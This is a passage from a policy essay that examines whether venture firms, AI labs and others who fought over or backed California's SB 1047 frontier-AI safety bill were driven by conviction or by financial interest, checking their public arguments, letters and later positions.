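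| Election spending | Support for candidates who share the belief, even where the firm has little to gain | Spending aimed at legislators who can affect the firm's costs | Little spending, and no campaigns against authors of well-designed bills |
| Federal control of AI | Opposition to strict rules from any government | Support for whichever government offers the cheaper rules | Support for overriding state laws only if a good federal law replaces them |

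The table treats each motive as if it acted alone, but an investor's financial interest can shape what he sincerely believes. Such an investor will often pass the tests for conviction because he will make the same argument to everyone. The test most likely to expose him is whether his opinion changes after his financial stake does, though that may take years.

Public arguments are the weakest evidence, since a believer trying to persuade legislators will talk about startups in their districts, just as someone protecting a commercial interest would. Comparing firms is better, but no two firms have exactly the same stake. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI depends almost entirely on its models. Comparing one firm before and after its stake changes avoids that problem, provided the bills under discussion and the evidence about AI's dangers haven't changed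 much in the meantime.

Reactions to milder bills distinguish objections on the merits from other motives quite well, but they do not always distinguish conviction from interest. An accelerationist may oppose a bill that costs little to comply with for fear of what will follow it, and an investor may oppose the same bill because they expect later laws to be expensive. Either motive can also lead someone to fund friendly candidates and to want federal law to override state laws. Better evidence is what opponents would accept in place of the state laws, and whether they ever supported a rule that would cost them money or opposed one that would have made them money.

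## What Andreessen Horowitz and its allies argued in public

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that allowing those deaths was a form of murder. Ten months later his firm sent Scott Wiener a 14-page letter opposing SB 1047. The letter focused on startups, certifications made under penalty of perjury, and interstate commerce, and mentioned AI's benefits to humanity in only half a sentence. The firm's allies focused on similar arguments. They may have opposed the bill because they believed slowing AI would cost lives, but chosen arguments that legislators would act on, or they may have opposed it for other reasons.

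### The campaign from June to September 2024

The investors' public campaign started late. Wiener released an outline of the bill in September 2023, and Y Combinator was among the first organizations he asked for comments, but a16z began campaigning only after the state Senate passed the bill on May 21, 2024. In a June 6 podcast for the firm, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) called the bill the tip of an iceberg of more than 600 AI bills across the country. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on June 19, Anjney Midha (2024), one of its general partners, urged people to read the bill, phone their Assembly members and post their objections on Twitter. He also said that founders and investors felt "blindsided", nine months after Wiener released his outline.

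Y Combinator sent its own letter that month, signed by about 140 AI startups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them." They also argued that the computing threshold would soon become arbitrary and that companies outside California would escape the rules, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

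Wiener answered both firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He corrected their claims one by one and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had asked for one.

Two weeks later, Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (2024) reported that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz planned to give their own money to groups supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk was also backing Trump but came out in favor of SB 1047 in August, so party loyalty doesn't explain the fight over the bill.

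Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, signed the firm's reply to Wiener on August 2. NVCA, the venture capital trade group, wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 6. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Newsom for a veto on August 22 in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). On August 28, the day the Assembly passed the bill, a coalition of technology and business groups also asked him for a veto, which the industry group Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI had already sent its own letter.

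Opponents also released a poll, which Astral Codex Ten criticized for describing the bill in slanted terms. When the two sides agreed on fairer wording, Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25.

Some of the lobbying took place in private. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied for a veto, had donated to Newsom's 2021 recall defense and helped organize the technology industry behind it. Astral Codex Ten was unsure whether money or belief motivated him, since he had no more invested in AI than many other people and had shown some signs of favoring innovation on principle. It also suspected that a16z was the loudest opponent but not the most influential. If that is right, the arguments that most influenced the September 29 veto may never have become public.

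The cost of the fight is also hard to determine from California's official disclosures. CalMatters (2024) calculated that companies and other organizations spent nearly $168 million lobbying the state from July to September 2024, a record for one quarter. Google spent the most, $10.7 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024), but it was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news publishers. LAist put Amazon's spending for the quarter at more than $918,000 and Meta's at nearly $366,000.

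California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024) includes lobbying filings, which list the bills lobbyists worked on without dividing the money among them. In one quarter, IBM paid an outside lobbying firm $28,000 for work on three bills, Amazon paid one $34,500 for six, and the California Chamber of Commerce paid one $15,000 for five, with SB 1047 among the bills in each case. An even split would put about $9,300, $5,750 and $3,000 toward SB 1047, not counting in-house staff. The collection has no entry for a16z, but it includes only filings that mention SB 892, a bill on government purchasing, so it would omit a firm that lobbied only on SB 1047.

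### Small startups and the threshold

The campaign's main message was that SB 1047 would hurt startups. Wiener replied that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz answered in its letter that early-stage startups "routinely" spent more than that on training. This was a great exaggeration, since few of the firm's own companies spent anywhere near that much.

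The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning. It quoted a clause that brought a fine-tuned version of a covered model under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and pointed out that the clause had no minimum cost. This was a fair correction to Wiener's summary, but it made little practical difference because that much computing would have cost about $42 million, at $2 per chip per hour with chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

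The firm then claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a "covered model derivative" had no threshold. But the bill placed its duties on developers, and Wiener had already explained that a company counted as a developer only if it spent $100 million on training or used a massive amount of computing for fine-tuning. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes.

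Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the threshold would soon cover ordinary companies. It compared the bill with the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now cover a smartphone. The comparison shows how quickly a fixed limit can become outdated, but those controls measured a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used in training. An iPhone 14, which the firm credited with 15.8 trillion operations a second, would need about 200,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations in the bill's threshold.

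The mistake was worse on the podcast. Midha's interviewer described the threshold as a number of operations per second, and said the bill's parameters would have made an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s a national security threat. At a billion operations a second, that computer would have needed about three billion years. Midha defined the unit correctly, but he reasoned that because better methods would let developers match today's best models with far less computing, the threshold would cover more and more models. In fact, a model that needed less computing would have been more likely to escape the bill. (Early drafts had also covered cheaper models with similar performance, so he may have been thinking of those.)

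The firm had a stronger argument when it complained that the state agency in charge of the computing threshold would have few limits on its discretion, although the agency could not change the $100 million condition.

### Prison for developers

In the most disputed sentence of the campaign, Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener called this "categorically false". The version of the bill at the time required a developer to submit a certificate, under penalty of perjury, describing "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" its model might reasonably cause and assessing the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer whose honest prediction turned out to be wrong would not have committed it.

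Opponents kept defending the claim. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cited the phrase "under penalty of perjury" and the maximum sentence of four years, and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The comparison would work only if Ford had lied about the car under oath. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* cited a state Senate committee's estimate that counties would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on incarceration because of the expanded crime of perjury. The committee therefore treated prison as a real possibility, but for people who committed perjury.

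Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but said that company officers would be swearing to judgments about risks nobody could measure. They might fear prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly asked how developers could know what protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed.

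This objection has some merit. California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true the same as one the person knows to be false, so an officer would have been unwise to swear flatly that a model was safe. But the certificate asked for an assessment of risk, and an officer could have written that the risk was uncertain. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" would have largely addressed any remaining fear. Instead, Wiener dropped the perjury provision on August 15.

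The firm also changed the statement it was defending. Wiener had objected to its claim, which appears in the June 19 interview, that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". In its reply, a16z quoted itself as warning of liability for "startups and their founders". It may have used that wording elsewhere, but the difference mattered because the two sides disagreed about whether the bill covered startups.

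Midha also claimed that the certificates would require developers to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. Lovely called this untrue because the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which, under its text, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Lovely was wrong to add that the bill had only ever required this, since the earliest drafts set a stricter test. NVCA was still quoting that test on August 6, four days after a16z had quoted the newer text. Neither version required the proof Midha described.

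### The rest of the firm's letter

Andreessen Horowitz described civil liability under the bill more accurately than Wiener did. The attorney general could have asked a court to have a model shut down or deleted before any catastrophe, although Wiener had written that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Andreessen Horowitz also noted that startups could suddenly lose access to a model they had built on if its developer had to shut it down, which was a real risk for companies the bill did not regulate.

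The section on California's economy was weaker. The firm noted that the state ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that Tesla and others had moved their headquarters away. None of these facts concerned AI. In its letter, NVCA argued nearly the opposite, that investment in California's AI startups was creating jobs and tax revenue that the bill would endanger. The firm's example of Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union was more relevant, although Apple's dispute was over competition rules for large platforms, not safety testing.

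The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not burden trade between states far more than the local benefits justify, and a16z put the benefits to California at "essentially nil." It added that state laws generally don't apply outside the state, so developers could avoid the bill by moving. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these points are in tension, because a law that companies can avoid by moving to Texas does little to burden business in Texas.

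The firm based its Commerce Clause argument on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. The firm correctly wrote that most of the justices supported weighing a law's burdens against its benefits, but it left out that California won, even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states. If California may set conditions on pork from Iowa, it can probably set some on AI models that companies in other states sell to Californians.

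The complaint about vagueness was partly justified. The firm objected that the definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", and Y Combinator feared that the bill might cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that he had matched the definition to European and federal ones, and that the computing and cost thresholds would exclude ordinary software anyway. But the firm was right that "reasonable assurance" had no settled meaning. The August amendments solved this by replacing the phrase with "reasonable care".

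Wiener had told a16z that the shutdown duty applied only to models in a developer's possession. The firm replied that in the July text this limit covered modified versions but not unmodified copies of the original model. If so, the draft had a gap, which the final text closed. The firm's other objections were weak. It said developers would need a kill switch in every model because they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it, but developers would know if they were about to spend $100 million on computing. It also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a backdoor in encryption, but a developer running a model on its own servers can shut it down by turning off the servers.

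Andreessen Horowitz rejected Wiener's claim that the bill protected open-source models. It correctly argued that an advisory committee and a promise of possible tax credits were not legal protections, and that a court might use the committee's guidelines against a developer. But it did not propose the obvious remedy of an exemption or a lighter duty for open models.

Near the beginning, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were quickly catching up and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. It mentioned China again when discussing companies leaving California, but didn't estimate how much the bill would slow American developers.

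### How often the letters appealed to humanity's future

The table counts four kinds of arguments in the letters and in Chamber of Progress' announcement, and counts a repeated argument once. National-security arguments include those about American leadership over foreign rivals, and civilizational arguments are those about AI's benefits to humanity. The table excludes technical arguments, such as the one about hackers and kill switches.

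| | Economic | Legal | National-security | Civilizational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| NVCA, August 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chamber of Progress, August 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 26 arguments, 22 are economic or legal, though someone else might divide them a little differently. The two civilizational arguments are brief. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned AI's "profound opportunities to provide broad social benefits" in a sentence about the bill's costs. NVCA ended by citing AI's promise for medicine, climate change and science. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a forecast that AI would add at least $2.6 trillion a year to the economy, but described the benefit as growth and profits for small businesses. None of them argued that people would die if AI were delayed.

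The economic arguments suited Sacramento because the state had a budget deficit. Y Combinator warned about the effect on capital gains taxes of "even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states", in a passage that Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reproduced. About six weeks later, NVCA wrote that "even a slight migration of AI startups out of the state" could hurt revenues. The resemblance suggests that the groups shared material, which is normal in lobbying. Concern for the California budget is unlikely to have been investors' original reason for the campaign.

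### What the firm told friendlier audiences

Besides legislators, a16z addressed the founders and engineers who listened to its podcast. If its partners' real reason for opposing the bills was humanity's future, they had the chance to say so there.

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies used harsher language outside their letters. In its letter, a16z called Wiener's goals "laudable" and promised to work toward a constructive approach. Midha had earlier dismissed the concerns behind the bill as "largely science fiction" and called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Chamber of Progress's coalition called the harms "theoretical" in its letter, but Chamber of Progress had earlier called them "science fiction fantasies" in a statement quoted by Pluribus News.

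The subjects were mostly the same, however. Midha talked about founders, open-source software, large companies with "armies of lawyers" and competition with hostile countries. He wanted more investment in AI for defense against attacks, but did not mention curing diseases, ending poverty or the growth of civilization. This is a little surprising if the manifesto's beliefs motivated the firm, since these listeners were probably the most likely to share them.

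The podcast is better evidence that a16z objected to more than the bill's details. When asked how he would regulate AI, Midha said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that the law should target people who misuse models. No amendment to SB 1047 could have satisfied him while the bill was still about developers' duties. His position explains, better than the firm's offer to keep talking does, why Wiener received no detailed proposal.

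The firm was also careless with facts elsewhere. Lovely recounted that a16z told President Biden in a November 2023 open letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their answers, had been "resolved". A researcher who led work on that problem at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus." Martin Casado, an a16z partner prominent in the fight against SB 1047, later retracted the claim but still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months afterward.

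### Two readings of the gap

There is a good case that the firm put its convictions into terms suited to legislators. Ramaswamy was a lawyer answering a letter from Wiener about jail, liability, relocation, shutdowns and open source, so he naturally wrote about those subjects. Similarly, people who believe that nature has value in itself also talk to politicians about jobs and asthma. Much of the policy in the letter, from its defense of open-source models to its reliance on existing criminal law, had already appeared in Andreessen's June 2023 essay, though the letter left out the philosophy behind it.

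The firm had also mixed accelerationist and commercial arguments before the bill existed. When Horowitz announced the firm's political donations in December 2023, he said he wanted an "optimistic, technology-enabled future" and complained in the same statement that "technology startups need a voice", as Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) reported. He may have seen helping startups as the practical way to achieve that future.

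On the other reading, the firm's motive was always commercial rather than philosophical. The policies it favored were also the ones that best protected its investments, and it argued for them mostly by talking about startups, even when it wasn't trying to persuade legislators. Nearly all of its factual errors about the bill made the bill look more burdensome, as one would expect from a firm protecting its money. Lovely concluded that the campaigners had put "their personal profits" ahead of the truth.

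That conclusion goes further than the evidence. People can exaggerate out of conviction as easily as for commercial gain, and Wiener's own mistake about when the attorney general could sue made his bill look milder. It would be more revealing if the firm had kept repeating a claim after learning it was false, but the record on that is mixed. After Wiener's correction, a16z did not repeat in its letter that developers must prove their models harmless, and made the narrower argument about perjury. But it left the June interview on its website, still uncorrected in 2026. Either the firm's lawyers were more careful than its investors, or the firm was content to let founders believe claims it would not put in a letter to a senator.

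We can therefore infer little about motive from the letters. The podcast is some evidence that Andreessen's grander beliefs were not the main reason, but it fits a narrower conviction that the law should punish people who misuse software and leave its makers alone. Casado defended that view at a Fortune conference in December 2024, as reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). He said that liability for developers would break with 30 to 40 years of policy, though it was "maybe" worth doing for AI. Andreessen, who compared delay to murder, could hardly have made that concession, so the firm's partners may have had different reasons for fighting the bill. Casado also said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He thought that he had been driving the conversation and that someone in his position should not have been.

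## OpenAI and its rivals: like stakes, different positions

SB 1047 would have put the same duties on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and by the summer of 2024 all four were likely to train covered models soon. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, Anthropic came close to endorsing it, and Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, backed it. Their disagreement suggests that money alone did not decide their positions, since all four had similar stakes.

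### Altman's request for a licensing agency

OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to explain, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for stricter rules than those in SB 1047. In his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, he called government intervention "critical" and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When a senator asked what he would do first, he proposed a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

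Altman could have taken the milder position of Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Two weeks later, Altman signed the statement on extinction risk.

SB 1047 would have required less than Altman had asked for. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their letter supporting the bill that it had no licensing regime.

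### OpenAI's letter against the bill

On August 21, 2024, six days after Wiener softened the bill, OpenAI (2024) sent him a letter opposing it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed it.

Kwon mainly argued that federal agencies should handle biological, chemical and nuclear threats because they are matters of national security. He added that states would compete with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks. This was his best point, since judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rare and partly secret knowledge. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers, so California would have needed far fewer experts than the licensing agency Altman had wanted.

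He also warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that engineers would leave California. Leaving the state would not have exempted a company from the bill. Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren to suggest that companies might withhold their models from Californians, but a company that did so would have lost a very large market. Altman had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act in May 2023, about a week after his Senate testimony, and withdrew it within days.

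Kwon argued that Washington was already acting, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. One bill gave congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, and the other two supported research and education. As Kwon described them, none of the bills would have required a developer to test a model. President Trump revoked the executive order five months later.

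Kwon accepted that states had a role in preventing biased hiring and deepfakes and in helping to build data centers and power plants. Laws on hiring mostly bind employers, and new data centers would have helped OpenAI directly.

Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill," as quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models but objected only to a state being in charge of them. Wiener overstated OpenAI's position when he added, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of them.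 Wiener's stronger reply was that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

The next day, two former OpenAI employees answered the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They argued that the federal measures Kwon cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause catastrophe. If Congress ever passed a real law, it could override California's. Like Wiener, they noted that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required.

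They had reason to resent the company, which had threatened to take away equity worth millions of dollars unless departing staff gave up the right to criticize it. But readers don't need to trust them on most of their points about the bill, because anyone can compare the bill with the promises. Their charge that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be "in good faith" is harder to check.

### Hypocrisy, principle or competition

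Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of calling for regulation when none had been proposed and opposing it once there was an actual bill. They quoted his promise, in a 2015 email about founding OpenAI, to "aggressively support all regulation." A person can consistently want a federal license and oppose a state law, even if the change looks bad. The charge of hypocrisy also doesn't explain what OpenAI wanted instead.

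Competition alone could explain why OpenAI changed its mind about regulation. In May 2023 no rival had a model as good as its GPT-4, and a licensing system would have made it harder for rivals to catch up. By August 2024 Anthropic and Google had models of similar quality, so OpenAI could have lost customers if a release was delayed.

But SB 1047 would have bound OpenAI's American rivals too. If every lab has to spend a month on tests, none falls behind the others, and a careful lab no longer loses business to a less careful one. A company under competitive pressure therefore has a reason to welcome a common rule, unless it expects its rivals to interpret "reasonable care" more loosely or fears foreign companies outside the law's reach. OpenAI was also raising billions of dollars, and investors may have disliked a law that let a court block a release.

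Several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI's position may have shifted partly because the employees who worried most about catastrophe were no longer there to argue against the change.

### What OpenAI asked of Washington

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed in March that AI developers work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 only because it came from a state, it should have kept asking for binding federal rules rather than proposing a voluntary arrangement.

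Two months later, Altman told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier appearance, when he wanted a federal agency to license and audit models.

| | Altman, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required | Required | Voluntary | Required |
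| Audits | By a federal agency | Every year, by an outside auditor | Not proposed | Every year, by an outside auditor |
| Who could stop a release, besides the developer | A federal agency | A court | Nobody | Nobody |

OpenAI may have left a licensing agency out of its proposals because it thought the new administration, which was hostile to regulation, wouldn't accept one. That doesn't explain why the company wanted state safety rules lifted before any federal rules existed to replace them.

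OpenAI made a similar request of California in August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53. It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2025). The European code contains substantial safety commitments, but a company could have chosen a federal agreement instead, with whatever terms it and the agency negotiated.

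OpenAI's position had changed again by June 2, 2026, when it published a plan for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes duties that include yearly independent audits, incident reports, protection of model weights and safeguards for whistleblowers, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. The plan also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, a clear departure from the protections Lehane had requested in 2025.

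Under OpenAI's plan, federal evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary on the plan, contrasts this with a rival framework that would let the government block or reverse a release. On this point, OpenAI was still asking for weaker rules than Altman had requested in 2023.

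By then California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws, so a federal law modeled on them would have added fairly little to OpenAI's costs. It would also have stopped other states from going further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) praised the three states for creating a common standard, which he called "reverse federalism". But he warned against "policy creep" and wanted states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

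In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI gave up fairly little by endorsing them, since the legislature had already passed all four, and three mainly concerned auditors, organizations that assess AI risks, and companies that make synthetic DNA. The fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, would have put duties on OpenAI itself. Six days later, Lehane supported the mandatory outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before backed a federal mandate of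 this kind.

*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Lehane's talk of reverse federalism with the super PAC, partly funded by OpenAI's president, that wanted to override state laws. The title summarizes these disputes neatly, but OpenAI's own proposals show that the rules mattered too. OpenAI consistently, and probably sincerely, preferred federal authority over AI to California's, but it did not consistently want binding federal rules. A principle about federal authority therefore can't be the whole reason it opposed SB 1047.

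### What Anthropic asked Wiener to change

Anthropic also had a frontier lab's costs to consider, but it dealt with the bill clause by clause. On July 23, 2024, it sent the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee a seven-page letter headed "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). It promised to support the bill only if legislators made every change it asked for.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final bill include it? |
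|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Allow enforcement before any harm only for missing or false safety plans, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders over any violation |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater | Partly; the floor was $10 million |
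| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No; it stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the safety plan | No |

Anthropic made these requests because it had concluded from experience that state officials would probably prescribe the wrong precautions for such a young technology. It had written the industry's first safety plan of this kind less than a year before, and found many ambiguities as soon as it applied the plan to a product. It wanted each company to choose and publish its own precautions, then share liability if a defect in its plan contributed to a catastrophe.

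Anthropic also rejected the argument that a16z and Jeremy Howard made against holding developers responsible for misuse. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can't prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them.

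Under Anthropic's version, a company could have published a poor safety plan and followed it, and the state could have done little until a catastrophe had happened or was about to. Wiener's amendments therefore gave up some protection in return for wider support. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill but disagreed with some of the changes it had requested.

Anthropic (2024) assessed the amended bill in a letter to Newsom on August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the new text was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had suggested. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were unclear. The letter did not formally endorse the bill, but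 it was closer to an endorsement than to the opposition that Silicon Republic attributed to Anthropic the next day.

Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might be the best place to deal with risks to national security, but they disagreed about waiting for it to act. Amodei thought serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks could be possible within one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same duties under the bill and much the same view of who should ideally regulate them, but they reached opposite conclusions because Anthropic treated the danger as urgent.

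### The charge that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture

Anthropic's support may have been self-interested too. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company on X of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had backed SB 53 because there wasn't one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's important customers.

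The charge has more merit than this exchange suggests. Anthropic already had a safety plan, and in its August letter to Newsom it complained that some competitors had none or were vague about theirs. A law requiring such plans would have cost those competitors more than it cost Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for caution also helped it recruit researchers and win business customers, and public concern about AI made that reputation more valuable. Some of the amendments it requested, such as the longer deadline for reporting incidents, would have saved it trouble. Others would have helped companies that rent out computing power. Two of the largest, Amazon and Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic, as Telecomlive's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* noted.

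But Anthropic's amendments make it unlikely that the company was trying to use the bill against startups. It asked legislators to drop the new regulator from the bill, make it harder for a fine-tuned model to be covered, and let the state raise the computing and cost thresholds so that fewer models would be covered. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have tried to lower those thresholds and keep a powerful regulator that it could influence. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which would have required newcomers to get permission to build a powerful model, was much better suited to protecting an incumbent.

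OpenAI and Google's opposition also counts against Sacks's theory, since both had their own safety plans by mid-2024 and would have shared any advantage. The remaining commercial explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its reputation. It had told customers and employees that it took catastrophic risk unusually seriously, and it would have looked insincere fighting a bill aimed at that risk. But that reputation came largely from founders who had left OpenAI and built a company around those concerns.

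### Musk, Google and the labs' employees

Musk announced his support for the bill on August 26, 2024, saying that it was a tough call that would upset some people and that he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years. He supported it even though complying would have taken more work for his company, xAI, than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had already published safety plans.

Musk may have had other motives for supporting the bill. He was suing OpenAI, and xAI was behind its rivals, so he had less to lose from a law that slowed the leaders. But xAI needed to release models quickly to catch up, and the bill would have slowed it too. In March 2023, at about the time he was setting up xAI, Musk had also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so he was evidently willing to seek limits on all developers while building the technology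 himself.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, may have influenced him. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. When opponents accused him of a conflict of interest, he gave up about $20 million in AI company equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is a rare case of someone keeping the same position on the bill after his financial stake changed during the fight, although he still had a career in AI safety.

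Google wrote to Wiener about its concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had signed the extinction statement, as had Altman and Amodei, but their companies took different positions on the bill. Google also had interests that the smaller labs lacked, because the bill put duties on its cloud business and its wealth made it an attractive target for lawsuits.

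The four companies would have had the same legal duties, but their market positions differed. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot, Google had an advertising business to protect, Anthropic sold itself partly on safety, and xAI was a newcomer whose owner could ignore other shareholders. Once the companies had taken sides, each one's choice could be explained by commercial interest, but the same facts would have supported very different predictions beforehand. For example, a lab that was behind might have opposed the bill for slowing it down or welcomed it for slowing the leaders.

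Employees of the same company make a closer comparison than rival companies do, because they share a market position. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Many probably held shares that could have lost value if the bill had hurt their employers.

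The signers were a small, self-selected part of the workforce. Some worked on safety, which the bill would have made more important, and current employees would have gained whistleblower protection. Their executives usually owned far more stock and had to answer to investors. Even so, the signers from OpenAI and Google publicly contradicted companies in which many of them had a financial interest. That is better evidence of belief than a company's support for a bill it expects to profit from.

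## Meta before and after its bet on open-weight models

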